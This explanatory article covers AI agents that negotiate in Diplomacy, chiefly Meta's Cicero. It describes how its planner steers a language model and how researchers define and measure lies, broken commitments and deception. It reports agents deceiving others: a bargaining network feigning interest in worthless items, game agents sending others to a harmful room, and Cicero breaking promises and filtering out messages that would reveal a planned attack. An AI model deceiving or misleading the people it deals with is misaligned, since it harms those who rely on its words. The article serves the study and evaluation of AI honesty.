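# Language models with strategic planners: whether they make reliable multi-party agreements, and how their honesty is evaluated

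## What are these agents, and what would it mean for one to be honest?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) agents negotiate with people or other programs in ordinary language and then choose a move, which may or may not match what they said. Researchers have mostly studied such agents in games, where they can record every message and move and compare the two. The main test case is the board game Diplomacy. The best-known agent to play it is Cicero, which combines a language model with a planning algorithm. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta presented it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

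A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. In a game of Diplomacy, it can write "I'll support you into Munich" because people in that position often write such things. Predicting words does not by itself link that sentence to an order on the board or estimate whether the attack is a good idea. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI systems had become good at imitating human language, but that using language to communicate intentionally with people remained a major challenge.

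A planner has the opposite weakness. It is an algorithm that predicts what each party will do and picks the agent's own action by expected value, and it may play very well while being unable to make agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, measured how much the ability to make agreements helps. They let some Diplomacy agents that previously could not communicate agree on formal contracts about the next turn, without changing how they evaluated moves. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents. The contracts were binding, and the agents made them in a simple code rather than in English, so the figure is evidence for the value of coordination, not of a language model.

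The division of labour between language model and planner is less clear-cut than it was in 2022. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran a negotiation game in which each agent was a language model with no separate planner. At every step the model returned a private note, an optional chat message and optional code that moved its character or cast a vote. Current models can evidently do both jobs, but whether they do them well enough to make a separate planner unnecessary is an empirical question.

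### The rules of Diplomacy

Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), seven players each take one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Thirty-four provinces are supply centers, and each center a player controls sustains one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centers wins, but the survivors can agree to share a draw. The only element of chance is the random assignment of countries.

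Players negotiate for half an hour before the first turn and for fifteen minutes before each later one. They may meet in private and say anything they like, and even written agreements "do not bind a player". When the talks end, each player secretly writes an order for each of their units. All the players then reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can check a promise before acting on it.

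All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. It needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another country and gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. The supporting unit must itself be able to move into the target province, and its order must name exactly the move that the attacker makes. An attack on the supporting unit from any province other than the target cancels the support. A player who writes a legal order by mistake has to follow it.

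Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Tyrolia. Burgundy and Tyrolia both border Munich. If France attacks Munich alone and the German army holds, the attack fails. If Italy supports the attack, France takes Munich. The outcome depends on one of Italy's orders, which France cannot see until its own orders are final.

### How a planner weighs a promise

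Two learned functions do most of the work in a planner of this kind. A policy gives a probability for each action a player might take in a given situation. A value function estimates how well each player will end up doing from a given situation; in the agents of Kramár and colleagues it amounts to each player's chance of winning the game. To score a candidate action $a_i$ for player $i$ in situation $s$, the planner averages over what the others might do:

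$$\text{score}(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[V_i(T(s, a_i, a_{-i}))\right]$$

$\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $a_{-i}$ for the actions drawn from them, $T$ for the rules that turn everyone's orders into a new position, and $V_i$ for player $i$'s value in that position. Diplomacy allows between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal actions per turn, so a program cannot compute the average exactly and instead samples some likely actions.

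In a made-up example, France's chance of winning is 20% if it takes Munich, 12% if the attack fails, and 14% if it stays at home and defends. If France believes that Italy will support the attack with probability $p$, attacking gives it a $0.12 + 0.08p$ chance of winning, which exceeds 0.14 when $p$ is above one quarter. Italy's message affects France's planner only by changing $p$.

### What a reliable agreement is

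The rules of Diplomacy don't make agreements binding. "Reliable" can then mean several things, and a study that measures one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

The parties first have to reach an agreement, and in ordinary conversation it can be hard to tell whether they have. "Sounds good, let's talk next turn" may or may not be a yes. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem with formal protocols. In one, each agent proposes a single contract to each other agent, then picks one contract from those that involve it. Two agents have a deal only if they pick the same contract.

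An agreement must also be feasible. A fleet in Rome cannot support an attack on Venice because it could not sail there itself, so Italy cannot keep a promise to provide that support, even a sincere one. Feasibility becomes harder with more parties. Italy could promise the army in Tyrolia to France for an attack on Munich and to Austria for the defence of Trieste, but it could not keep both promises because the army can follow only one order. Kramár and colleagues studied protocols for deals between two agents at a time and left negotiation among three or more as an open question.

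Whether an agreement benefits the parties depends on what each could expect without it, which negotiation theorists call the no-deal baseline. A deal that raises Italy's chance of winning and lowers France's below that baseline is a bad deal for France, even if France happily agreed to it. (Germany, which loses Munich, is worse off either way. "Beneficial" here concerns only those who made the deal.)

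Lastly, the parties have to keep the agreement. Kramár and colleagues treat a contract as a restricted set of actions for each side, and a party keeps the contract by choosing from its set. This makes compliance easy to check but rather literal. Their "peace" contract rules out moving into the other side's occupied provinces, entering or holding its supply centers, and helping anyone else do so. An agent could follow all of these rules and still tell a third player where its partner is weak.

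One of these properties can hold without the others. Italy can keep its promise to support France, and France can still fail if an Austrian attack on Tyrolia cancels that support. Two parties can reach a feasible agreement that helps both, and one of them can still break it because it gains even more by doing so.

### Lies, broken commitments and misleading truths

An agent is reliable if its later actions match what it said, and honest if its words reflect what it believed and intended when it spoke. An agent that sincerely states its plans but keeps revising them can be honest yet unreliable. An agent that keeps every promise can still be dishonest if it misleads everyone about what its neighbours are doing.

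*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by the philosopher James Mahon, gives the usual starting point for defining a lie. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

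Read strictly, this definition makes it impossible to lie to a robot, because the speaker must believe the listener is a person. Researchers who study AI negotiation generally ignore that restriction. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, for example, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked human players to mark their lies to Cicero as well as to each other.

A broken commitment is a promise to act that the speaker does not keep, whatever the reason. Wongkamjan and colleagues test for one without considering the speaker's beliefs. If player $i$ promised the action $a_{\text{msg}}$ and finally submitted the set of orders $A_{\text{final}}$, the commitment is broken when $a_{\text{msg}} \notin A_{\text{final}}$.

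Philosophers use the word "palter" for a literally true statement chosen to produce a false belief. In Mahon's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. Mary truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that they had a date the night before. Deceptive omission is withholding information, rather than making a true statement, to leave the listener with a materially false picture. Neither is a lie on the standard definition, which requires the speaker to state something they believe is false.

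It is harder to say whether a bluff is a lie. A bluff is a claim about what the speaker will do, or the least they will accept, that they do not expect to honour. If the speaker wants it to be believed, it meets the standard definition of a lie. But the philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view Mahon discusses, holds that a lie also requires a context in which the speaker vouches for the truth of the statement. On this view, two negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their limits are not lying when they do so. This does not seem to excuse most false promises in Diplomacy, even though the rules let players say anything. Players act on each other's promises, and could hardly coordinate an attack otherwise, so a false promise usually works by being believed. Mahon adds that Carson's view seems to imply that notoriously dishonest people cannot lie to those who distrust them, and Carson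 himself had called this result unacceptable when a rival definition produced it.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, and it can be entirely honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues detect it by comparing a player's plans before the talks with the player's final orders. If France had not planned to attack Munich, but Italy suggested it and France then ordered it, they count Italy as having persuaded France, whether Italy pointed out a real opportunity or invented one.

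### Narrow and broad definitions of deception

Deception ordinarily means deliberately causing or maintaining a false belief in someone, by lying or by other means. Studies of AI agents differ in what they count as deception, and their main figures depend heavily on that choice.

Casey and colleagues attribute a narrow definition to Ward and colleagues (2023), in which the deceiver must intentionally and successfully induce a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses nearly the same wording, with the condition that the deceiver does not believe the thing to be true. This is a little looser than requiring the deceiver to believe it false, because it covers someone who doesn't know whether a bridge is safe and convinces a traveller that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. The difference may matter for language models, which can assert things without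 a settled estimate of whether they are true. Casey and colleagues also mention a different narrow standard, from Ren and colleagues (2025), that looks only at statements contradicting the speaker's own beliefs and so allows misleading truths.

Broader definitions of deception go back to a 1977 account by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. For them, deception also includes making a person lose a true belief, preventing them from gaining one, or merely allowing any of this to happen, for instance by not correcting a mistake one has noticed. Their broadest definition does not require intention.

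The main objection is that keeping someone uninformed does not give them a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Casey and colleagues cite Mahon's entry in support of a broad notion of deception that includes leaving others with an incomplete picture. The entry sets out such definitions, but it also presents this objection and treats the narrow definition as the traditional one. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* reproduces the philosopher's middle position that deliberate withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. This is close to what "deceptive omission" means above.

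The difference is large in practice. In Casey and colleagues' game, four agents divide themselves among four rooms, and only one agent knows which room is harmful. They classified that agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 runs. They categorised only one run as a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, and three as bluffs. In all the other deceptive runs, the informed agent either proposed the harmful room to someone else, or stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there. Proposing the room would probably count as deception on most definitions, but definitions differ on whether silence does when the other agents never suspected that anyone knew. Casey and colleagues report the categories separately, so a reader can apply a stricter standard.

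### Italy, France and Munich

The example with three armies can be extended by adding an Austrian army in Bohemia, which also borders Munich. During the talks, Italy writes to France, "I will support your army from Burgundy into Munich." France attacks. When the players reveal their orders, Italy's army in Tyrolia is supporting an attack on Munich from Bohemia instead, but Austria never ordered that attack. Italy's support fails, and so does France's attack. At least three explanations fit these facts.

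Italy may have planned this all along. In that case, the promise was a lie, and if France believed it, Italy deceived France under the narrow definition too.

Italy may instead have meant what it wrote and later decided that it would rather see Austria in Munich, in which case it broke a commitment without lying. It also deceived France by omission if it changed its mind during the talks and kept quiet so that France would go on counting on the support. It did not if it changed its mind while writing orders, because the rules forbid conversation then and it had no chance to warn anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat an uncommunicated change of plan as deception in both cases, even without deceptive intent, because it affects what the listener believes and decides.

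Or Italy meant to write "Bur" for Burgundy but wrote "Boh" for Bohemia. The order was legal, so it stood. Italy broke its commitment but did not deceive anyone, except under Chisholm and Feehan's widest definition of deception, which includes causing a false belief unintentionally.

In a fourth story, Italy writes to France, "My army in Tyrolia will have orders to support an attack on Munich." The message is true and makes France no promise, but Italy doesn't say whose attack the army will support, and France draws the conclusion Italy wanted.

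| What happened | Lie? | Broken commitment? | Deception, narrow definition | Deception, intentional omissions included | What the messages and moves contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy planned it all along | Yes | Yes | Yes, if France believed the promise | Yes, if France believed the promise | A promise to France, no matching order |
| Italy changed its mind | No | Yes | No | Yes, if Italy chose not to warn France | A promise to France, no matching order |
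| Italy mistyped the order | No | Yes | No | No | A promise to France, no matching order |
| Italy said only true things | No | No | Yes, if France drew the false conclusion | Yes, if France drew the false conclusion | No promise to France, no matching order |

An evaluator who has only the messages and the moves can separate the misleading truth from the other three stories, because the text contains no promise to support France, but cannot tell whether the wording was deliberately ambiguous or just careless. The planned betrayal, the change of mind and the typing error leave identical records. A later apology does not help much. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a player who claims to have "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" may be lying to cover up a broken commitment. An Italy that planned the betrayal might choose "Boh" so that it could use this excuse.

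Automatic detection adds errors of its own. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector of broken commitments had a precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) of 0.51 and a recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) of 0.71. For every 100 real broken commitments, it would find 71, miss 29 and raise about 68 false alarms. They attribute the low precision to errors in translating complex English into game moves and to a definition that only works at the level of single moves. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not distinguish between a planned betrayal, a change of mind and a typing error.

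To tell those apart, an evaluator needs evidence of what Italy intended and when. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked human players to enter their planned moves before the talks and to mark their own lies. For Cicero, they used the intended moves the program had logged. A model's own written reasoning is weaker evidence. Casey and colleagues collected a private note from each agent but left it out of their classification because the model writes it on request, with information that someone records it.

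When the agent is a program, an evaluator can also rerun the game under changed conditions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a notion of intention that can be tested this way. In its example, a defender is usually strong and occasionally weak, and an opponent attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender therefore stands firm even when weak. To test whether it does so to prevent an attack, the evaluator can fix the opponent's behaviour so that it never attacks. The defender would then retreat whenever it was weak, so it had stood firm to prevent the attack.

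For Italy, this test would show whether the promise was meant to bring about France's attack. It would not show whether the promise was a lie, because Italy would have wanted France to attack even if it sincerely intended to help. To test for a lie, the evaluator could stop the talks right after the promise and collect Italy's orders. Italy would order the support if it only changed its mind later, but not if it had already planned the betrayal. If the agent's choices are partly random, the evaluator would need to rerun this several times and report how often Italy orders the support.

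## How does a planner control what a language model says?

Before Cicero writes to another player, its planner chooses Cicero's move for the turn and works out which move by that player would suit Cicero best. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves. Researchers had already tried separating strategy from wording in simpler negotiations, largely because models that learned the two together had problems.

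### Separating strategy from wording

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a single neural network to bargain in English. Two negotiators had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each of them. Neither could see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The network learned from 5,808 human conversations to predict the next word and, at the end, the division of the items. It produced fluent English but conceded too easily. It averaged 4.7 points out of 10 against people, who averaged 5.8.

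Lewis and colleagues then added a form of planning. Before each message, the network wrote ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. They combined this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results it gets rather than on human examples. The network then scored slightly higher than people, 4.6 points to 4.2. Both scores are low because the network bargained so stubbornly that only 57% of conversations ended in a deal, down from 77%. The procedure did not favour accurate messages. The network sometimes showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it so that it could "compromise" later by giving the item up, though nobody had designed it to do so.

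Rewarding a model for results could also make its language worse. When Lewis and colleagues let two copies of the network learn from each other, both copies drifted away from human English, so the researchers kept one fixed. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) tried to solve this by representing each message in terms of the sentences and actions likely to follow it. The model could plan with those representations before choosing its words. This raised its scores and let it learn by playing itself without drifting away from human English.

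In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues explicitly separated choosing a move from putting it into words. Their agents haggled over second-hand goods from Craigslist. Simple rules turned each incoming message into a short code, so that "How about 150?" became propose(price=150). A "manager" chose a reply in the same code, such as a counter-offer of 245. A generator then looked for a suitable sentence in a database of human messages and filled in the price.

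He et al. compared reinforcement learning on words with reinforcement learning on these codes. A word-level model rewarded for profit used just three sentences for 82% of its messages. People rated its behaviour 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.8 for the code-level model. But the code-level model still negotiated badly. It repeated its offer and refused to move, and only 22% of its conversations ended in a deal. Another version, which imitated people's choice of code and followed a hand-written rule to split the difference on price, reached a deal 75% of the time. Separating strategy from wording protected the language and made the strategy easy to change, but someone still had to supply a good strategy.

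The codes had fewer than ten types, which is too few for planning a joint attack, though enough for haggling over a bicycle. Cicero instead uses the orders of the game Diplomacy as its code.

### Teaching the language model to follow a plan

Meta (2022) describes four steps behind each of Cicero's messages. Cicero first predicts what everyone will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then refines those predictions with a planner and chooses moves for itself and the recipient. Next, it generates several candidate messages that fit those moves. Finally, it filters out the bad ones.

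Bakhtin and colleagues started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text. They trained it further on 40,408 games from the website webDiplomacy, which contained almost 13 million messages between human players. The model learned to predict each message from the sender's earlier conversations with all six other players, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating. During play, the researchers set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate good players.

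Bakhtin and colleagues added an intent to these inputs to tie the wording to the planner's decision. They define a message's intent as the actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take, this turn and over the next few, if they exchanged no more messages. The model learned during training which words go with which intents, and the planner supplies the intent during play.

The human players had never recorded their intents, and the orders they eventually gave are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans after a later message. So Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate "intent model" to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as labels. To label a message, they cut the conversation off right after it and added an invented closing line from each side, "I've entered those orders." This made the intent model predict what the players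 would do if they had just agreed.

They also tried to keep liars out of the intent model's training data. For this they gave each turn a "lie score":

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation on turn $t$, $D_t$ is that turn's dialogue, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation once everyone has moved. $M$ is a list of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". A dialogue model estimates how likely player $i$ is to open the next turn by sending player $j$ one of these complaints. The turn's score is the highest estimate for any pair of players. Bakhtin and colleagues removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

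The lie score is clever because it needs no labelled lies, but it measures how likely an accusation is, not whether anyone lied. A player who mistyped an order would probably get a high score, since the victim would still complain, while one whose lie had no visible effect on the board would get a low score. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the 5% cut-off, and it does not estimate how often people lie in Diplomacy.

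This seems to have been good enough for labelling messages. On 194 messages that Bakhtin and colleagues labelled by hand, a basic intent model predicted the orders mentioned in the message 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreement lines raised it to 93%, and removing suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

The dialogue model still learned from all the messages, including the lies. Suppose a human playing Italy wrote to France, "I will support you into Munich," and then betrayed France. The intent model learned mostly from people who did what they said, so it labels this message with the support order rather than the betrayal. The dialogue model then learns to match a promise of support with a plan to give support, even when the promise was false. As a result, its training includes few examples of messages that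 contradict the plan they are paired with.

### Predicting moves with piKL

The planner has to predict what the other players will do. The simplest method is imitation, which means training a model on human games to predict orders from the board and the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a player can easily manipulate such a model with a false message. In one position, the model gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. In human games, people usually send such a message only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as strong evidence of one.

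The opposite approach is to ignore human games and let a program learn by playing against itself. This has worked very well in chess and Go, but in games that involve cooperation the program can learn habits that no human partner shares. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested such an agent on Diplomacy without messages and found that it predicted only 29% of human players' orders correctly.

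Jacob and colleagues' own method, piKL, combines the two. It starts from an imitation model's prediction, which they call the anchor policy, and moves away from it where another action pays better. Each player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected value, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies and $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from the anchor and is zero when they are the same. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor. With a very large $\lambda$, piKL reproduces the imitation model, and with $\lambda$ near zero it predicts that players choose the actions with the highest expected value.

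Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL finds the policies by repetition. In round $t$, it calculates the value $Q_i^{t-1}(a_i) = u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}^{t-1})$ of each action against the others' current policies. It then computes a new policy for every player and averages it with the earlier ones:

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\exp\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\,\pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^{\Delta t}$$

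An action's probability therefore starts at what the imitation model gives it and grows exponentially with its value. If one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, its odds relative to the other are about 2.7 times what they are under the imitation model.

In a made-up example, Italy has promised Austria that it will stay out of Trieste. Based on the conversation, the imitation model assigns probability 0.8 to Italy keeping the promise and 0.2 to Italy attacking. Italy's expected share of the final score is 0.30 if it keeps the promise and 0.50 if it attacks. If the other players' policies stay fixed, these values don't change, so the first round of planning gives the answer.

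At $\lambda = 1$, the two actions have weights of $0.8e^{0.30} \approx 1.08$ and $0.2e^{0.50} \approx 0.33$. Dividing each by their sum gives a 77% chance that Italy keeps its promise and a 23% chance that it attacks, so the temptation to attack has little effect. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are $0.8e^{3} \approx 16.1$ and $0.2e^{5} \approx 29.7$, which give a 35% chance that Italy keeps its promise and a 65% chance that it attacks. The promise still affects the prediction, because without the anchor piKL would predict a certain attack.

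The same calculation protects against the message about Belgium. False thanks can change the anchor, but they do not make the move to Belgium more valuable, so piKL shifts its prediction back towards the better move. Cicero has no separate lie detector for incoming messages, and instead uses the anchor to infer what a message would normally mean and the values to check whether the sender would gain by doing something else.

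Jacob and colleagues tested how much anchoring is useful in Diplomacy without messages. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% more than a planner with no anchor and predicted human orders better. These scores come from games against other programs.

Cicero uses a version of piKL with several values of $\lambda$, because some people stick to convention more than others. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version for an agent that played without messages. In a 200-game tournament, two versions of that agent had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. In Cicero, $\lambda$ varies between 0.001 and 0.3, adjusted for the first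 turn and for how uncertain the position is. In the Trieste example, a player with $\lambda = 0.3$ keeps the promise 67% of the time, and a player with $\lambda = 0.001$ practically never does.

### Predicting players who talk in private

Conversations are private, so if Cicero and France are planning to attack Germany, their messages must not affect Cicero's prediction of Germany's orders. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately for each pairing of itself with another player, using an anchor that depends only on that pair's conversation. For the other five players, each run uses a policy that ignores messages.

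This leaves out the agreements that other players make among themselves. Cicero cannot read their messages to each other, but it can account for the likelihood that allies will act together. It samples 1,000 combinations of moves from its separate predictions and gives more weight to moves that tend to occur together, such as an attack and another player's support for it.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how a single message can change Cicero's moves. In their example, Cicero plays France, is fighting England, and has just proposed a truce. If England accepts on condition that France pulls back its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet as agreed. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks too. In a third version, England accepts on condition that France also moves two armies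 away from the coast. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

### How Cicero chooses its own move

Having predicted the others' joint policy $\pi_{-i}$, Cicero plays the action

$$a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i}\left[u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

The anchor $\tau_i(a_i)$ is now the probability that a human in Cicero's position would play $a_i$ after the same conversation. A promise to Austria raises the anchor probability of staying out of Trieste, which makes that action a little more attractive.

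The promise affects Cicero's choice only a little. If Cicero is playing Italy, keeping the promise scores $0.30 + 0.003\ln 0.8 \approx 0.299$ and attacking scores $0.50 + 0.003\ln 0.2 \approx 0.495$, so Cicero attacks. When the imitation model gives an 80% probability to keeping the promise and 20% to attacking, the advantage this adds to keeping it is $0.003\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 0.004$. Any larger gain from attacking outweighs that, on a scale where the average player's score is 0.143. Even if the imitation model gave a 99% probability that a human would keep the promise, a gain of 0.014 would be enough for Cicero to break it.

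Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately gave Cicero a weaker anchor than the one it mostly assumes for other players. A strong anchor helps predict humans, who often do the conventional thing, but it would also make Cicero copy their mistakes. The drawback of the weaker anchor is that Cicero's earlier messages have very little influence on its choice when another move looks better.

The values don't reflect a player's reputation for honesty either. Simulating conversations would have taken too much computation, so Bakhtin and colleagues trained the value function on games that the program played against itself without messages. Its inputs include the board and recent orders but not messages. An attack on Trieste is therefore worth 0.50 whether or not Italy has promised to stay out, even though a betrayed Austria might be much more hostile afterwards. The value function may capture some of the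 usual consequences of attacking a neighbour, but not the additional consequences of having lied to one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game.

### From a plan to a message

Once Cicero has a plan, it sets its own half of the intent to the action it currently expects to play. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule to make Cicero as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, and accepted that it might reveal information.

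The recipient's half is more like a suggestion. Cicero takes the recipient's possible actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the top choice, according to both piKL and a model of human conversation, and picks the one that is best for Cicero. A proposal to France is therefore something France might plausibly do, and it often would benefit France, but Cicero chooses it for its own benefit.

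The intent also includes moves for the next few turns, which the planner does not choose. Bakhtin and colleagues used a model that imitates humans to generate these moves, partly to save time and partly because the future position was so uncertain. When Cicero writes "I'll help you take Warsaw next year", it has not calculated whether helping would be in its interest.

In one example, Cicero plays England and receives three different plans for the same position. If the plan is to take Belgium with French help, it asks France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" If the plan is to help France take Belgium, it offers France support. If the plan involves Norway and not Belgium, it asks what France has in mind for Belgium.

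To measure this control, two Diplomacy experts rated messages in 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. Given only the conversation, the model wrote messages consistent with its plan 76% of the time. Adding the board and other game information raised this to 83%, and adding the intent raised it to 93%. The share of messages the experts considered particularly good rose from 21% to 29% and then 37%. The experts also co-wrote the study and had picked the positions for being interesting, so these percentages may not hold for ordinary positions. The comparison between versions is more informative because all of them faced the same positions.

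### The filters

The remaining errors mattered because Cicero sent over a hundred messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore put several filters between the dialogue model and the other players.

The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones. To make the damaged messages, Bakhtin and colleagues swapped place names, removed parts of the preceding conversation or had a weaker model fill in missing words. On a test set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense. On the larger set used for tuning, it caught 90% but rejected 63% of all messages when only 24% were nonsense, so about two thirds of the messages it rejected were fine. That is tolerable when the model can write another message, and the messages that passed were only slightly shorter on average.

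The intent filter is meant to reject messages that contradict Cicero's plan. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimates the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the candidate message, and the filter rejects the message if it noticeably lowers that probability. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the filter caught 65% of the messages it should have rejected, but also rejected 24% of the messages that had nothing wrong with them.

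The recall figure is weak evidence. Only 20 of the 1,013 messages in the test contradicted the plan, and the filter caught 13 of them. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere between about 40% and 85%. Bakhtin and colleagues also chose the filter's threshold using the same messages, which tends to make a result look better than it is. Precision was very low, since the filter rejected about 240 messages that did not contradict the plan along with the 13 that did. But the test also suggests that outright contradictions were rare even before filtering, at about 2% of messages in five games played by an early version of Cicero.

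The value filter is meant to remove messages that are accurate but unwise. If Cicero plans to attack Austria, for example, a message based on that plan might reveal the attack to Austria. For each of eight candidate messages, the filter reruns piKL to predict how the recipient would respond, then calculates how well Cicero's planned action would do against that response. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three and picks at random from the other five. Bakhtin and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they preferred the accepted one 62% of the time and the rejected one 38% of the time.

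Other filters removed insults, repetition and talk about things outside the game. A separate model decided whether to write to a player. This model did not have access to Cicero's plan, but Bakhtin and colleagues added a rule that Cicero should try to contact anyone it planned to cooperate with that turn.

### What the design secures

When Cicero describes its own move for the current turn, the description usually matches what it plans to do at that moment. Cicero has to choose an action and then write a message consistent with it, whereas the network of Lewis and colleagues could send whichever sentence led to the best deal. Cicero's planner never gives the language model a false plan to put into words. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although critics dispute this.

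The constraint applies only when Cicero writes the message. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. Suppose it tells Austria that it will stay out of Trieste, and then Germany offers to help it attack. The offer can change Cicero's plan, and the promise to Austria counts against the change only through the small anchor term. In the terms used earlier, attacking would then be a broken commitment and not a lie. The design does not require Cicero to warn Austria. If Cicero does write to Austria again, the message will be based on the new plan, but the value filter will tend to remove any version that reveals the attack.

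In fast games, Cicero's messages could also differ from its current plan. To answer quickly, it used a separate machine for its conversation with each player and one more to update its orders. The machines worked independently, so the one writing to France did not pause to process a new message from Austria and could describe a plan that Cicero had already dropped on another machine. Cicero also contradicted itself to the same player. In one test game, it suggested that Italy move to Venice and later told Italy that it was "not a fan" of the move.

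A message can also match the plan while leaving out the part that matters most to the listener. In the example with three plans for England, one plan is to convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. Cicero tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. It sends Russia exactly the same question under another plan that has no attack in the Barents Sea. The question fits both plans, so the intent filter has no basis for rejecting it. The value filter would favour it over a message that mentioned the attack.

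### How well Cicero played

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy between August and October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The games ended after the game year 1908. Each player's score depended on the square of their supply center count, divided by the sum of those squares for all seven players.

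Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Nine people had a higher average than Cicero, but six of them had played only once. No one wrote anything during the games to suggest they thought they were talking to a program, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure may have helped to hide Cicero's mistakes, since people also make mistakes when they hurry.

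The league results show that the whole system played well, but not how much each part contributed. To find out, Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games between different versions of Cicero and agents that only imitated human players. The planner clearly mattered. One Cicero against six imitation agents scored 32%, while one imitation agent against six Ciceros scored 4.5%. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%.

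The simulations provide no evidence that controlling the messages raised Cicero's score. Against imitation agents, a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%, slightly more than the full system. Against six Ciceros, it scored 14.5%, about an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the first result to the number of messages. Removing the filters lets more messages through, and imitation agents become friendlier to anyone who writes to them a lot, almost regardless of content. People would presumably be less forgiving of nonsense, so this result is little evidence of how the version without intents would have done in the league. The best evidence for the intents is still the expert ratings, which measure the quality of messages, not whether they help Cicero win.

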